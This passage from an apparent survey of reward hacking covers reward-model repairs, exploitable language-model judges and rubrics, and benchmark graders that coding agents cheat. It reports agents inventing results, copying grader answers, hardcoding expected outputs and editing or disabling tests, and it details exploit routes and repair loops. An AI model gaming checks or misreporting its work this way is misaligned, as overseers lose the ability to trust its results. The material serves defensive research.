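Suppose the description has only two numbers, for accuracy and confidence, with weights of 2 and 1. A careful answer described by (3, 1) scores 7, and an overconfident one described by (2, 4) scores 8. The direction from the first to the second is (−1, 3), and the part of the weights along it is (−0.1, 0.3). Subtracting this part once (α = 1) gives weights of 2.1 and 0.7, and both answers score 7. Reversing the ranking requires a larger α. If α is 1.5, the careful answer scores 7 and the overconfident one scores 6.5. Liu and colleagues selected values of α from 1.1 to 2.5.

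For the benchmark, two lawyers wrote or revised good answers to professional questions, and GPT-5-mini made a flawed version of each by adding one flaw while preserving its length and structure. Combined with general-purpose pairs from an existing collection, these gave 1,203 pairs covering 13 types of flaw. One 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the good answer only 21.4% of the time when the flawed version omitted necessary caveats.

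Liu and colleagues report that, on the types of flaw they targeted, their edits improved eight reward models by an average of 21.1 percentage points. The edited models also outperformed the stronger of two fine-tuning methods by an average of 13.7 points. Editing raised the 3-billion-parameter model's share of correct choices from 46.5% to 82.9%, compared with 54.3% after fine-tuning. But on a separate set of hard mathematics pairs, the edit lowered the same model's share from 36.2% to 28.9%. These tests used fixed pairs of answers, so they cannot show whether a policy would find a different flaw to exploit.

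### Discounting fragile updates

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts how much the policy learns from each score. Its algorithm is a variant of GRPO, in which an answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The sign of the advantage matters most because it determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely, and some signs would flip if the weights in the scoring layer were slightly different.

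The smallest change in the weights that could flip the sign is

Δ = |advantage| / distance,

where distance is how far the answer's description h lies from the group's average description. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error it allows for. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, one at a distance of 2 and the other at a distance of 10. Their values of Δ are 0.25 and 0.05. If ε is 0.1, the first advantage is multiplied by 0.6 and the second by −1, so training makes the second answer less likely even though it scored above average.

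Ono and colleagues tested this on summarisation and instruction following, using a separate reward model as the target. In most settings, their policies won more comparisons than those from four other methods, including an ensemble. The method assumes that the reward model's mistakes are fragile, which may be false for a style it strongly overrates. Discounting can also appear to reduce gaming only because it slows training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the full training reward alongside a stronger judge's score to rule this out for its own method.

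### Collecting fresh labels

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model's accuracy on answers the current policy didn't produce can be misleading, because training changes the policy's answers. The direct remedy is to pause training, have people compare some of the current policy's answers, and retrain the reward model on their choices. If the policy has started to invent citations in 30% of its answers, about 100 of 200 fresh pairs will include at least one such answer, while the original data may contain none.

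Ono and colleagues (2025) describe a method that makes better use of existing labels by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the current policy's answers. For example, an answer that the current policy is five times as likely to produce as the old policy counts five times as much. The reward model still cannot learn about a trick that appears in none of the old examples.

### Judges that accept empty answers

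Language-model judges sometimes approve almost empty answers. In the study Gupta and Joshi cite for this, researchers submitted isolated symbols and generic opening phrases as answers. Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. In another study, judges that generate a written verdict were fooled by simple patterns up to 77.9% of the time, while models that only output a score resisted them.

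Such answers can come to dominate a policy's outputs during training. When one policy was trained against a vulnerable judge, 94% of its outputs became the same short phrase. With a different judge, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps.

After that second experiment, the same researchers hardened the judge by searching for short strings that changed its verdict and fine-tuning it to resist them. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the median fell from 168 to 40. The hardened judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. However, a new search found other strings that these judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

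Whether the remaining strings matter depends partly on how often a policy writes them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) considers strings that a policy writes in about 4% of its answers and a judge accepts about 10% of the time. One answer in 250 would then earn an undeserved reward, or about one per step and 300 over the whole run in those training runs. The researchers had seen a policy exploit a specially built judge with about that many undeserved rewards. If a policy writes a string only once in 100,000 answers, the same run would probably never reward it, even if the judge accepted it 31% of the time. But the hardening experiment used only one policy and one judge, and another policy might write the remaining strings more often.

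When judges reason before grading, policies can still learn to exploit them, including the judge trusted to check the results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) first trained policies against an ordinary 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policies' scores from that judge rose quickly, but their scores from a larger judge improved little. After the small judge was fine-tuned to imitate the larger one, policies trained against it scored well with both, partly because they had learned to mislead judges. One policy restated the user's request as specific requirements that its own answer met. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a benchmark graded by a language model.

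### When a more accurate grader is not a better teacher

Most of these repairs aim to make a grader more accurate, but accuracy on a benchmark does not reliably predict how well the grader will train a policy. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

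One possible reason is that accuracy, like a false positive rate, does not measure whether a policy can exploit the grader's mistakes. It also doesn't measure the gap between scores. A grader that gives a right answer 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49 ranks them as accurately as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but the gap is 40 times smaller. If training uses the scores directly, the updates are smaller too. GRPO avoids this by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but that also magnifies small errors when the scores are close together.

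How the grader is used also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, the results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family.

Large differences in a judge's accuracy still matter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, replacing a rule-based mathematics checker with a far more accurate model improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist trained better policies than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on RewardBench.

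### Rubrics and what they omit

A rubric is a checklist written for a particular prompt, with a weight for each criterion. A judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is

(weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight.

For a question about a painkiller, the rubric might give 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the maximum dose and 2 for a warning about liver disease. An answer with the drug and the warning but no dose scores 0.7. The points for each criterion show the developer that the dose is missing, which a single overall grade would not. But an answer that includes all three items and also makes a false claim about another drug scores 1, because no criterion covers that claim.

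The quality of the rubric's criteria affects the result. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's errors from omissions in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They compared the judges with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

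The weaker judge's errors grew more common during training. On HealthBench, the policy trained against it peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended. Both judges credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was similar.

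Training with the stronger judge did not improve the answers overall. The panel compared medical answers from the policy trained with that judge to the original model's answers. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows how the panel's ratings changed on a seven-point scale.

| Quality rated without the rubric | Change after training |
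|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The probable cause is what the rubrics rewarded. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

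Leaving out criteria is sometimes less harmful. In another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, incomplete rubrics lowered a policy's score more gradually than reversed criteria, which cut it from 23.4 to 2.9. Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics may have done more damage because they gave so little weight to a whole class of faults, but the evidence for this is correlational and comes from one training run per setting. The panel may also share some of the judges' errors. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to faults, adding criteria for specific ones, or updating the rubric during training, but have not tested these changes.

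## Making automatic tests harder to cheat

Confident or well-formatted writing does not raise a score on unit tests or other automatic checks, but these checks can fail in two ways. Some check too little, so wrong work passes. Others run where the agent can reach them, so it can alter the result or read the answers. These problems need separate fixes, because extra tests do not help if the agent can edit them all, and a suite that passes wrong programs will still pass them when the agent cannot reach it.

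### How tests and graders fail

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found both weaknesses while testing 13 models on longer tasks, such as processing data and searching logs. In one task, the agent had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. The checker confirmed only that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed, so one agent invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. In another task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. One agent found a folder where the grader kept the correct entries and copied them.

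The instructions did not mention that folder, so the agent broke no stated rule. NIST argues that the test is still less valid if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, because the score then no longer measures what the evaluator thinks it does. In one of NIST's examples, agents were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. Some agents searched the project's version history and found information from after the bug was fixed.

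Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed past incidents like these in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and sorted the flaws into eight classes. Three concern what the grader checks: loose text matching, gaps in the scoring logic, and judges that can be misled by the text they grade. The other five concern access. The agent and the grader may share an environment, the agent may be able to reach the answers, the grader may run the agent's code, the grader may trust output that the agent can influence, or the agent may have permissions it does not need.

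They then built BenchJack, a tool that guides a coding agent through a benchmark's code to find such flaws and write a working exploit. On nine of ten well-known agent benchmarks, the exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or the entire benchmark. The most common causes of the near-total failures were shared environments and trust in the agent's output. The exploits came from a deliberate search with access to the benchmarks' code, so these results don't measure how often ordinary agents cheat.

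### Grading in a separate environment

When an agent can tamper with its grader, the basic fix is to run the grader in a separate environment. The agent works in one container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. When it finishes, the developers copy only the required outputs into a fresh container that holds the tests, and run the tests there. If the agent has edited its copy of the tests or replaced the program that runs them, those changes remain in the first container.

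The list of files to copy matters because, if the developers copy the agent's whole working folder, they may copy a fake test or an altered software library along with the solution. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, draft the list automatically. Their program runs a known correct solution in a disposable container and records which files the solution changes. The first list is deliberately broad, and later repairs shorten it.

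Separation alone stopped many known exploits. Zeng and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to earn full marks on 102 command-line tasks without doing the work and gave it descriptions of eight published exploits. It succeeded in 95.4% of its attempts against the original graders and in 18.3% after separation.

However, some graders have to run the agent's code. In KernelBench, for example, the task is to write faster programs for graphics processors, so the grader must run each program to time it. Moving the grader to another container does not prevent the submitted program from interfering with the grading while it runs. Zeng and colleagues therefore also timed these programs from a separate process. In one task, they had to run the submission as a user without permission to change the reference files.

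Isolating a test may also require restricting internet access. According to NIST, the evaluation company Scale AI caught models using their search tools to look up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

Thaman tested four measures together: restricting which files agents could read, protecting the grader's files and rejecting malformed output, checking each step, and randomising intermediate results. The share of runs with an exploit fell by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Protecting the grader and rejecting malformed output reduced exploits by only 41.5% without the other measures, and restricting file access by only 36.9%, so the measures seem to block different routes. Part of the combined reduction is automatic, because Thaman counted any reading of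 the grader's private files as an exploit, and agents cannot read files that are no longer there.

### Testing more than the visible cases

A suite that checks too little needs more tests, preferably ones the agent has not seen. How many it needs depends on the kind of wrong program. A program that stores the expected outputs will fail almost any new input, so a single hidden test may be enough to catch it. But suppose a program is wrong on only 2% of inputs. If the tests draw inputs at random, the chance that it passes k of them is

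0.98^k,

which is 94% for three tests, 82% for ten and 13% for a hundred. If the tests never include the kind of input on which the program fails, adding more of them does not help.

In an early demonstration that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, and models' measured success fell by up to 19–29%. Developers may not have to strengthen every test suite, since in Zhang's experiment with leaky code tests, repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes finding weak suites by fuzzing the verifier before any model has trained against it. Fuzzing is a standard software testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs to see where it fails. One fault the paper describes is a verifier that treats a program's printed output as evidence that the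 program works.

Another way to vary a test is an isomorphic check, in which the grader changes the names in a problem but keeps its logic, and sees whether the answer still holds. Suppose a model is given eight numbered parcels, told that parcels 2, 5 and 7 are fragile, and asked to state a rule. The designer wants an answer such as "a parcel is fragile if it contains glass", but "parcels 2, 5 and 7 are fragile" fits the examples equally well. If the grader renumbers the parcels, the rule about glass still works, but the list no longer identifies the fragile ones.

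In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues applied both an ordinary check and an isomorphic check to the same answers to logic problems. They found shortcuts of this kind in models trained to reason by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as GPT-5 and Olmo3, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. Gupta and Joshi reported that one model listed cases on up to 74% of hard tasks.

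They also trained models against each check. With the ordinary check, the reward and the true score began to separate after about 250 steps, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the isomorphic check, the gap stayed close to zero. The method suits problems where a program can safely change the names. It would be harder to apply to a bug in real software, where other code depends on those names. It would also miss a false rule about the parcels' contents, since renumbering the parcels does not change those.

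### Attacking and patching the grader

Designers will miss some loopholes, so another approach is to have a model attack the grader, fix the loopholes it finds, and attack again. Zeng and colleagues asked three models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the graders' code, and found at least one exploit in 409 of them (22%). Fixing one exploit is often not enough. Agents passed a task that required a working virtual display by using fake software packages, a fake process or a fake program that printed the expected text, and a defence against any one of these could leave the others open.

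Their repair loop starts from the separated grader. An attacker model gets up to three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds and a judge confirms that it cheated, a second model proposes a patch to the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files to copy. The patch must pass checks that honest solutions still work. The attacker then tries to cheat on the patched version. The loop runs for at most 15 rounds.

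The question was whether a weaker model could make a grader harder for stronger models to cheat. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna attacked and repaired the graders. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then tested the repaired graders without seeing anything from the attack-and-repair loop. To offset its weakness, Luna could read the graders' code.

The main test used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used collection. Each stronger model made three honest attempts at each task and three attempts under each of three kinds of attack. In every attack, the researchers told the model to cheat and gave it either no further help, descriptions of published exploits, or the grader's current code. The table shows the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

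| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original grader | After separation | After up to 15 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The two stages stop different attacks. Separation defeated most of the published exploits, so Opus 5 did better without their descriptions than with them. It barely affected an attacker that could read the grader's code, and only the repairs lowered its success rate. The pattern was similar for the other two models. The success rate of attacks without help fell from 43.5% to 7.8% for Sol and from 23.2% to 8.2% for Gemini, but attacks with access to the code still succeeded 49.3% of the time for Sol and 40.2% for Gemini.

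More rounds of repair lowered the attack success rate, but by less each time. When Opus 5 had the grader's code, its success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, then to 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. Repeated repair also worked better than a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, which left the rate at 83.3% with the same checks on honest solutions.

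One task, a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why. The attacker first submitted its own version of the tests, so the repairing model restricted submissions to the corrected source file. The attacker then disabled a comparison function that the tests used from another library. When the repairing model replaced the function, the attacker overwrote the replacement, and later it skipped tests or ended the run early. Each later weakness became the attacker's best option only after a repair had removed an easier one. When given the code, Opus 5 beat the version with a single repair in all three attempts and the final version in none.

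Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with parts removed. Without separation, attacks using known exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time after 15 rounds of repair. When the weaker attacker could not read the grader's code, Opus 5, which could, ended with a success rate of 91.2% instead of 63.1%. A developer should therefore give the code to the model that searches for flaws, even if the agent that is eventually graded will never see it.

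The loop left more ways to cheat in other collections of tasks. On 155 automatically generated command-line tasks from the SETA collection, Opus 5's rate of successful cheating without help fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. On 53 KernelBench tasks, that rate fell from 93.1% to zero, but Opus 5 still cheated successfully 81.1% of the time when given the code. Model fees were modest, at an estimated $1.45 per Terminal Bench task and $4.42 per KernelBench task, excluding some of the judging and preparation.

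After one round of patches, almost none of the exploits BenchJack had originally found still worked. But when Wang, Li and colleagues ran the tool again, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Those four already had features such as strong isolation, and three rounds of patching reduced the exploitable share to below 10% on all of them and to zero on two. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after patching. A rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits.

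These figures are not comparable with Thaman's 0.8%, because nobody told Thaman's agents to cheat. Their exploit rate depends on how inclined they are to cheat as well as on how easily they can. A policy in training isn't told to cheat either, but it makes many attempts, and each success makes the exploit more likely next time. For training, the share of tasks that an attacker can beat at all may therefore matter more than its success rate per attempt. With the grader's code, Opus 5 cheated in at least one of three attempts on 71.6% of the repaired Terminal Bench tasks, compared with 17.6% without help.

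Whether to plan for the higher figure depends partly on whether the grader's code is secret. An agent may be able to read the code in the environment, or may have seen it in training if the developers published it. Zeng and colleagues did not train a policy against their repaired graders, so it is unknown how much the repairs would reduce gaming during training. They also relied on Sol, one of the attackers, to judge which successful attacks were really cheating, and its mistakes would affect all the reported rates.

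### Confirming that honest solutions still pass

A grader that rejected everything would resist every attack, so developers have to test each repair on honest work. Zeng and colleagues used three checks. A reviewing model rejected repairs that weakened real tests or changed what the task required. A program then reran known honest solutions, all of which had to pass. Finally, a model that had not seen the reference solution or the grader's code had to solve the task from its original instructions.

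Removing all of these checks lowered Opus 5's success rate on honest attempts from 91.2% to 71.2%. It also lowered the success rate of attacks made with the grader's code, to 57.5%, so a developer who measured only attacks would have preferred the worse grader. Removing only the known solutions lowered the success rate on honest attempts to 87.6%.

Leaving out only the fresh attempt left average honest success unchanged at 91.5%, but the fresh attempt did reveal individual faults. In an image-classification task, a patch accepted all 11 known solutions but blocked a new one that needed an extra file. The repairing model added the file to the list and kept the new defences.

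Tests written by language models especially need this kind of checking. In the audit of software-repair tasks described earlier, an automated attacker got known wrong patches past the tests, and models wrote new tests to close the gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of these new tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. The audit also found that known wrong patches could pass on at least a quarter of the tasks in R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks. A loop that ran repairs in a container before accepting them fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

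Tests written by people can reject correct work too. In early 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. According to the research group Epoch AI and the technology site The Decoder, at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose these problems because models often failed them, so the figure does not apply to the other 362. But many apparent failures on the benchmark's hardest problems may have been correct work. Wang, Li and colleagues cite the audit for the opposite fault, tests that wrong solutions could pass.

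Tests that reject correct work can also encourage cheating, because an agent whose correct program fails has no honest way to pass. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found signs of this in an experiment with 154 programming-contest problems, where each agent could read and edit the tests. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several valid outputs. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote the expected answers into its program on four of these nine problems and one of the other 145. Anthropic's Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145, and Google's Gemini CLI did so on two of the nine and none of the 145. Nine problems are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but all three agents cheated at a far higher rate when the tests were faulty.

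### Detecting cheating inside a test

Developers can also leave a loophole open and try to detect its use. EvilGenie compared three detection methods. The researchers held back about 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests per problem, checked whether the agent had edited the test files, and asked language models to judge the final program. People then reviewed the flagged programs.

The hidden tests did little to help identify cheating. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test, which was meant to be a sign of cheating. Seven of them had cheated, three used a shortcut that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, a shortcut passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests covered the problem poorly. Some programs with stored answers failed even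 the visible tests, so a search limited to passing programs would have missed them.

The judges were more reliable on problems with sound tests than on the nine faulty problems, where even people might disagree about what counts as cheating. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program and missed no known case of cheating. But the researchers had only 12 confirmed cases across the whole experiment, and they did not read every program that all the methods had passed. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues point out that another study found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench, where an agent edits a large existing project.

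They still consider hidden tests useful as a cheap first filter in large studies. Hidden tests usually cost less to run than a judge, and an agent cannot influence them by putting instructions in its program, as it might with a judge. When a problem's tests were sound, no program with stored answers passed all the hidden tests.

Planting a loophole in a test can make cheating detectable without the need for judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) put files such as a hidden solution into text games and used a program to record whether an agent opened them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) did the same in 89 command-line tasks, with a folder that held each task's solution and tests. Each recorded access is real, but it does not prove that the agent copied what it read. The program also misses any cheating that does not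 involve the planted files, so the recorded rate is a lower limit.

If an agent rarely exploits one kind of loophole, that is weak evidence about how it will behave with another. Four recent models cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in the EvilGenie benchmark, but on 78–100% of those in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and only a cheating program can pass.

### What a formal proof certifies

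In a proof language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so an agent cannot pass with an argument that merely sounds convincing. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended.

For example, suppose someone translates "every number between 1 and 10 has property A" as "every number less than 1 and greater than 10 has property A". No such number exists, so the statement is true whatever A is, and an agent can prove it without learning anything about A. Translation can also make a true claim impossible to prove. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. The statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, although its author probably meant ordinary subtraction.

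Gupta and Joshi summarise an audit that reported 4,833 flaws in five formal benchmarks. Some statements were empty in this way, which inflates scores, as do loopholes in the surrounding software. Others were impossible to prove, which lowers scores. The auditors had mechanical proof of 398 flaws. The rest are less certain, since whether a formal statement matches an informal one depends partly on what the author meant.

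The gap is greatest when a model writes the formal statement as well as the proof. One system translated answers to mathematics problems into Lean and then tried to prove them. The kernel checked the proofs, but only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right. That was still accurate enough to be useful in training. One model trained with the system checking the answer a model gave most often averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the known answers. For a claim with no known answer, someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the one they wanted proved.

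## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

Even a repaired proxy usually has undiscovered faults, so developers also limit how far optimisation moves the policy. To set the limit, they need some idea of how much optimisation is too much.

### How the target score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the score on a target changes as a policy is optimised harder against a proxy for it. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The gold model's score was the target, and a smaller model's score was the proxy. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxies, using either best-of-n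 or reinforcement learning. As the proxy score rose, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. If π(y) is the new policy's probability of giving answer y, and π₀(y) is the reference policy's, then

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum covers all answers and the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy uses a list in 1% of its answers and the new policy uses one in 50%, and they otherwise behave alike. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats.

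For best-of-n there is a shortcut:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 64 answers gives a divergence of 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10 nats for the best of 60,000.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

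reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is how fast the target improves at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n curve would peak at a score of 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. It would return to zero when d is 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Best-of-n is therefore somewhat self-limiting, because most developers can't generate enough answers to do the worst damage.

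The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it gives an infinite slope. Larger reward models and more training labels led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

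Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial model than best-of-n sampling did to achieve the same improvement. A developer therefore can't assume that a divergence that is safe for one method is safe for the other.

With random error like that in the schools example, the target would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. The target probably fell because the policy had reached answers on which the proxy was systematically wrong.

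Later work confirms that the fall can occur when the target is a real measure of success. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the chosen answers peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

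But the target does not always fall. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised random proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and decision trees, and the target fell after rising in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail, since the researchers generated both the proxies and the targets at random. In Zhang's more realistic experiment with leaky code tests, a faulty proxy did little measurable harm.

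The gold model is itself only a proxy for what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar arrangement and found that a policy could game even their larger reward model under enough optimisation pressure. A rising gold score therefore does not prove that the answers are still improving.

### KL penalties

In reinforcement learning, developers usually base the penalty for leaving the reference policy on KL. Training then maximises

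average proxy score − λ × KL,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy by this formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each answer by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. If λ is 1 and one answer scores 2 points more than another, its odds relative to the other answer rise 7.4 times. If λ is 0.5, they rise 55 times.

The penalty is easy to use because the developer has to supply only a reference policy and a value for λ. But the formula doesn't depend on how accurate the proxy is, so the penalty can't guarantee that the target will improve.

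In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, making the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warn that these results may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the tail of the error's distribution matters for proxies in general. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−kt) for every positive k. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if proxy scores under the reference policy have a heavy tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL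 divergence from the reference policy.

The proof constructs such a policy. Suppose that the reference policy's average score is zero, and choose a large threshold t and a desired average c. Now raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, and otherwise leave the policy's behaviour alone. The high-scoring answers contribute at least t × c/t = c to the average. If the reference policy scored above t with probability q, the change costs about

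(c/t) ln[(c/t)/q]

nats. With a heavy tail, q is greater than e^(−kt) once t is large enough, so ln(1/q) is less than kt and the cost is less than about ck. This holds for every positive k, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t grows.

Suppose the reference policy scores above t with probability q = 1/t², and the new policy does so with probability c/t, where c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new policy scores above t in one answer in 100, compared with one in a million for the reference policy, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If q were e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

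When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise the proxy while differing so little from the reference policy that the average of any light-tailed quantity barely changes. If the target is light-tailed, almost all of the increase in the proxy is therefore error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

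Light-tailed error is harmless in this sense if it is also independent of the target. In that case, if the target is also light-tailed with no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty towards zero raises the target without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice. It would fail, for example, if a reward model overrated confident answers and the policy were most confident when it was wrong.

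The researchers also checked the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random text were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for texts that Starling would score very highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it in 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

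These results suggest that the errors had light tails, but the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and newer reward models may behave differently. A developer can remove the danger by setting upper and lower limits on the reward. A pass-or-fail test already has such limits, though a policy can still game it, as the "python" experiment showed. Limits can also distort the goal. For example, if a large loss already earns a trading program the minimum reward, the program has no incentive to avoid a ruinous one.

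### Stopping early

If developers can run regular trusted checks, they can stop training when the trusted score peaks. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs no trusted scores during training, but it requires an upper limit on how far the proxy can differ from the target.

The rule uses the geometry behind the theorem on unhackable proxies, in which each reward has one uphill direction in the space of action frequencies. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy's uphill direction and the target's. If θ is less than 90° and the policy can move in the proxy's uphill direction, the target improves too. But the policy eventually reaches a boundary, because it cannot take an action less than 0% of the time. It then has to turn and climb the proxy at some angle φ to the proxy's uphill direction. The target's uphill direction may be a further θ away, so the next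 step could lower the target if φ + θ is more than 90°.

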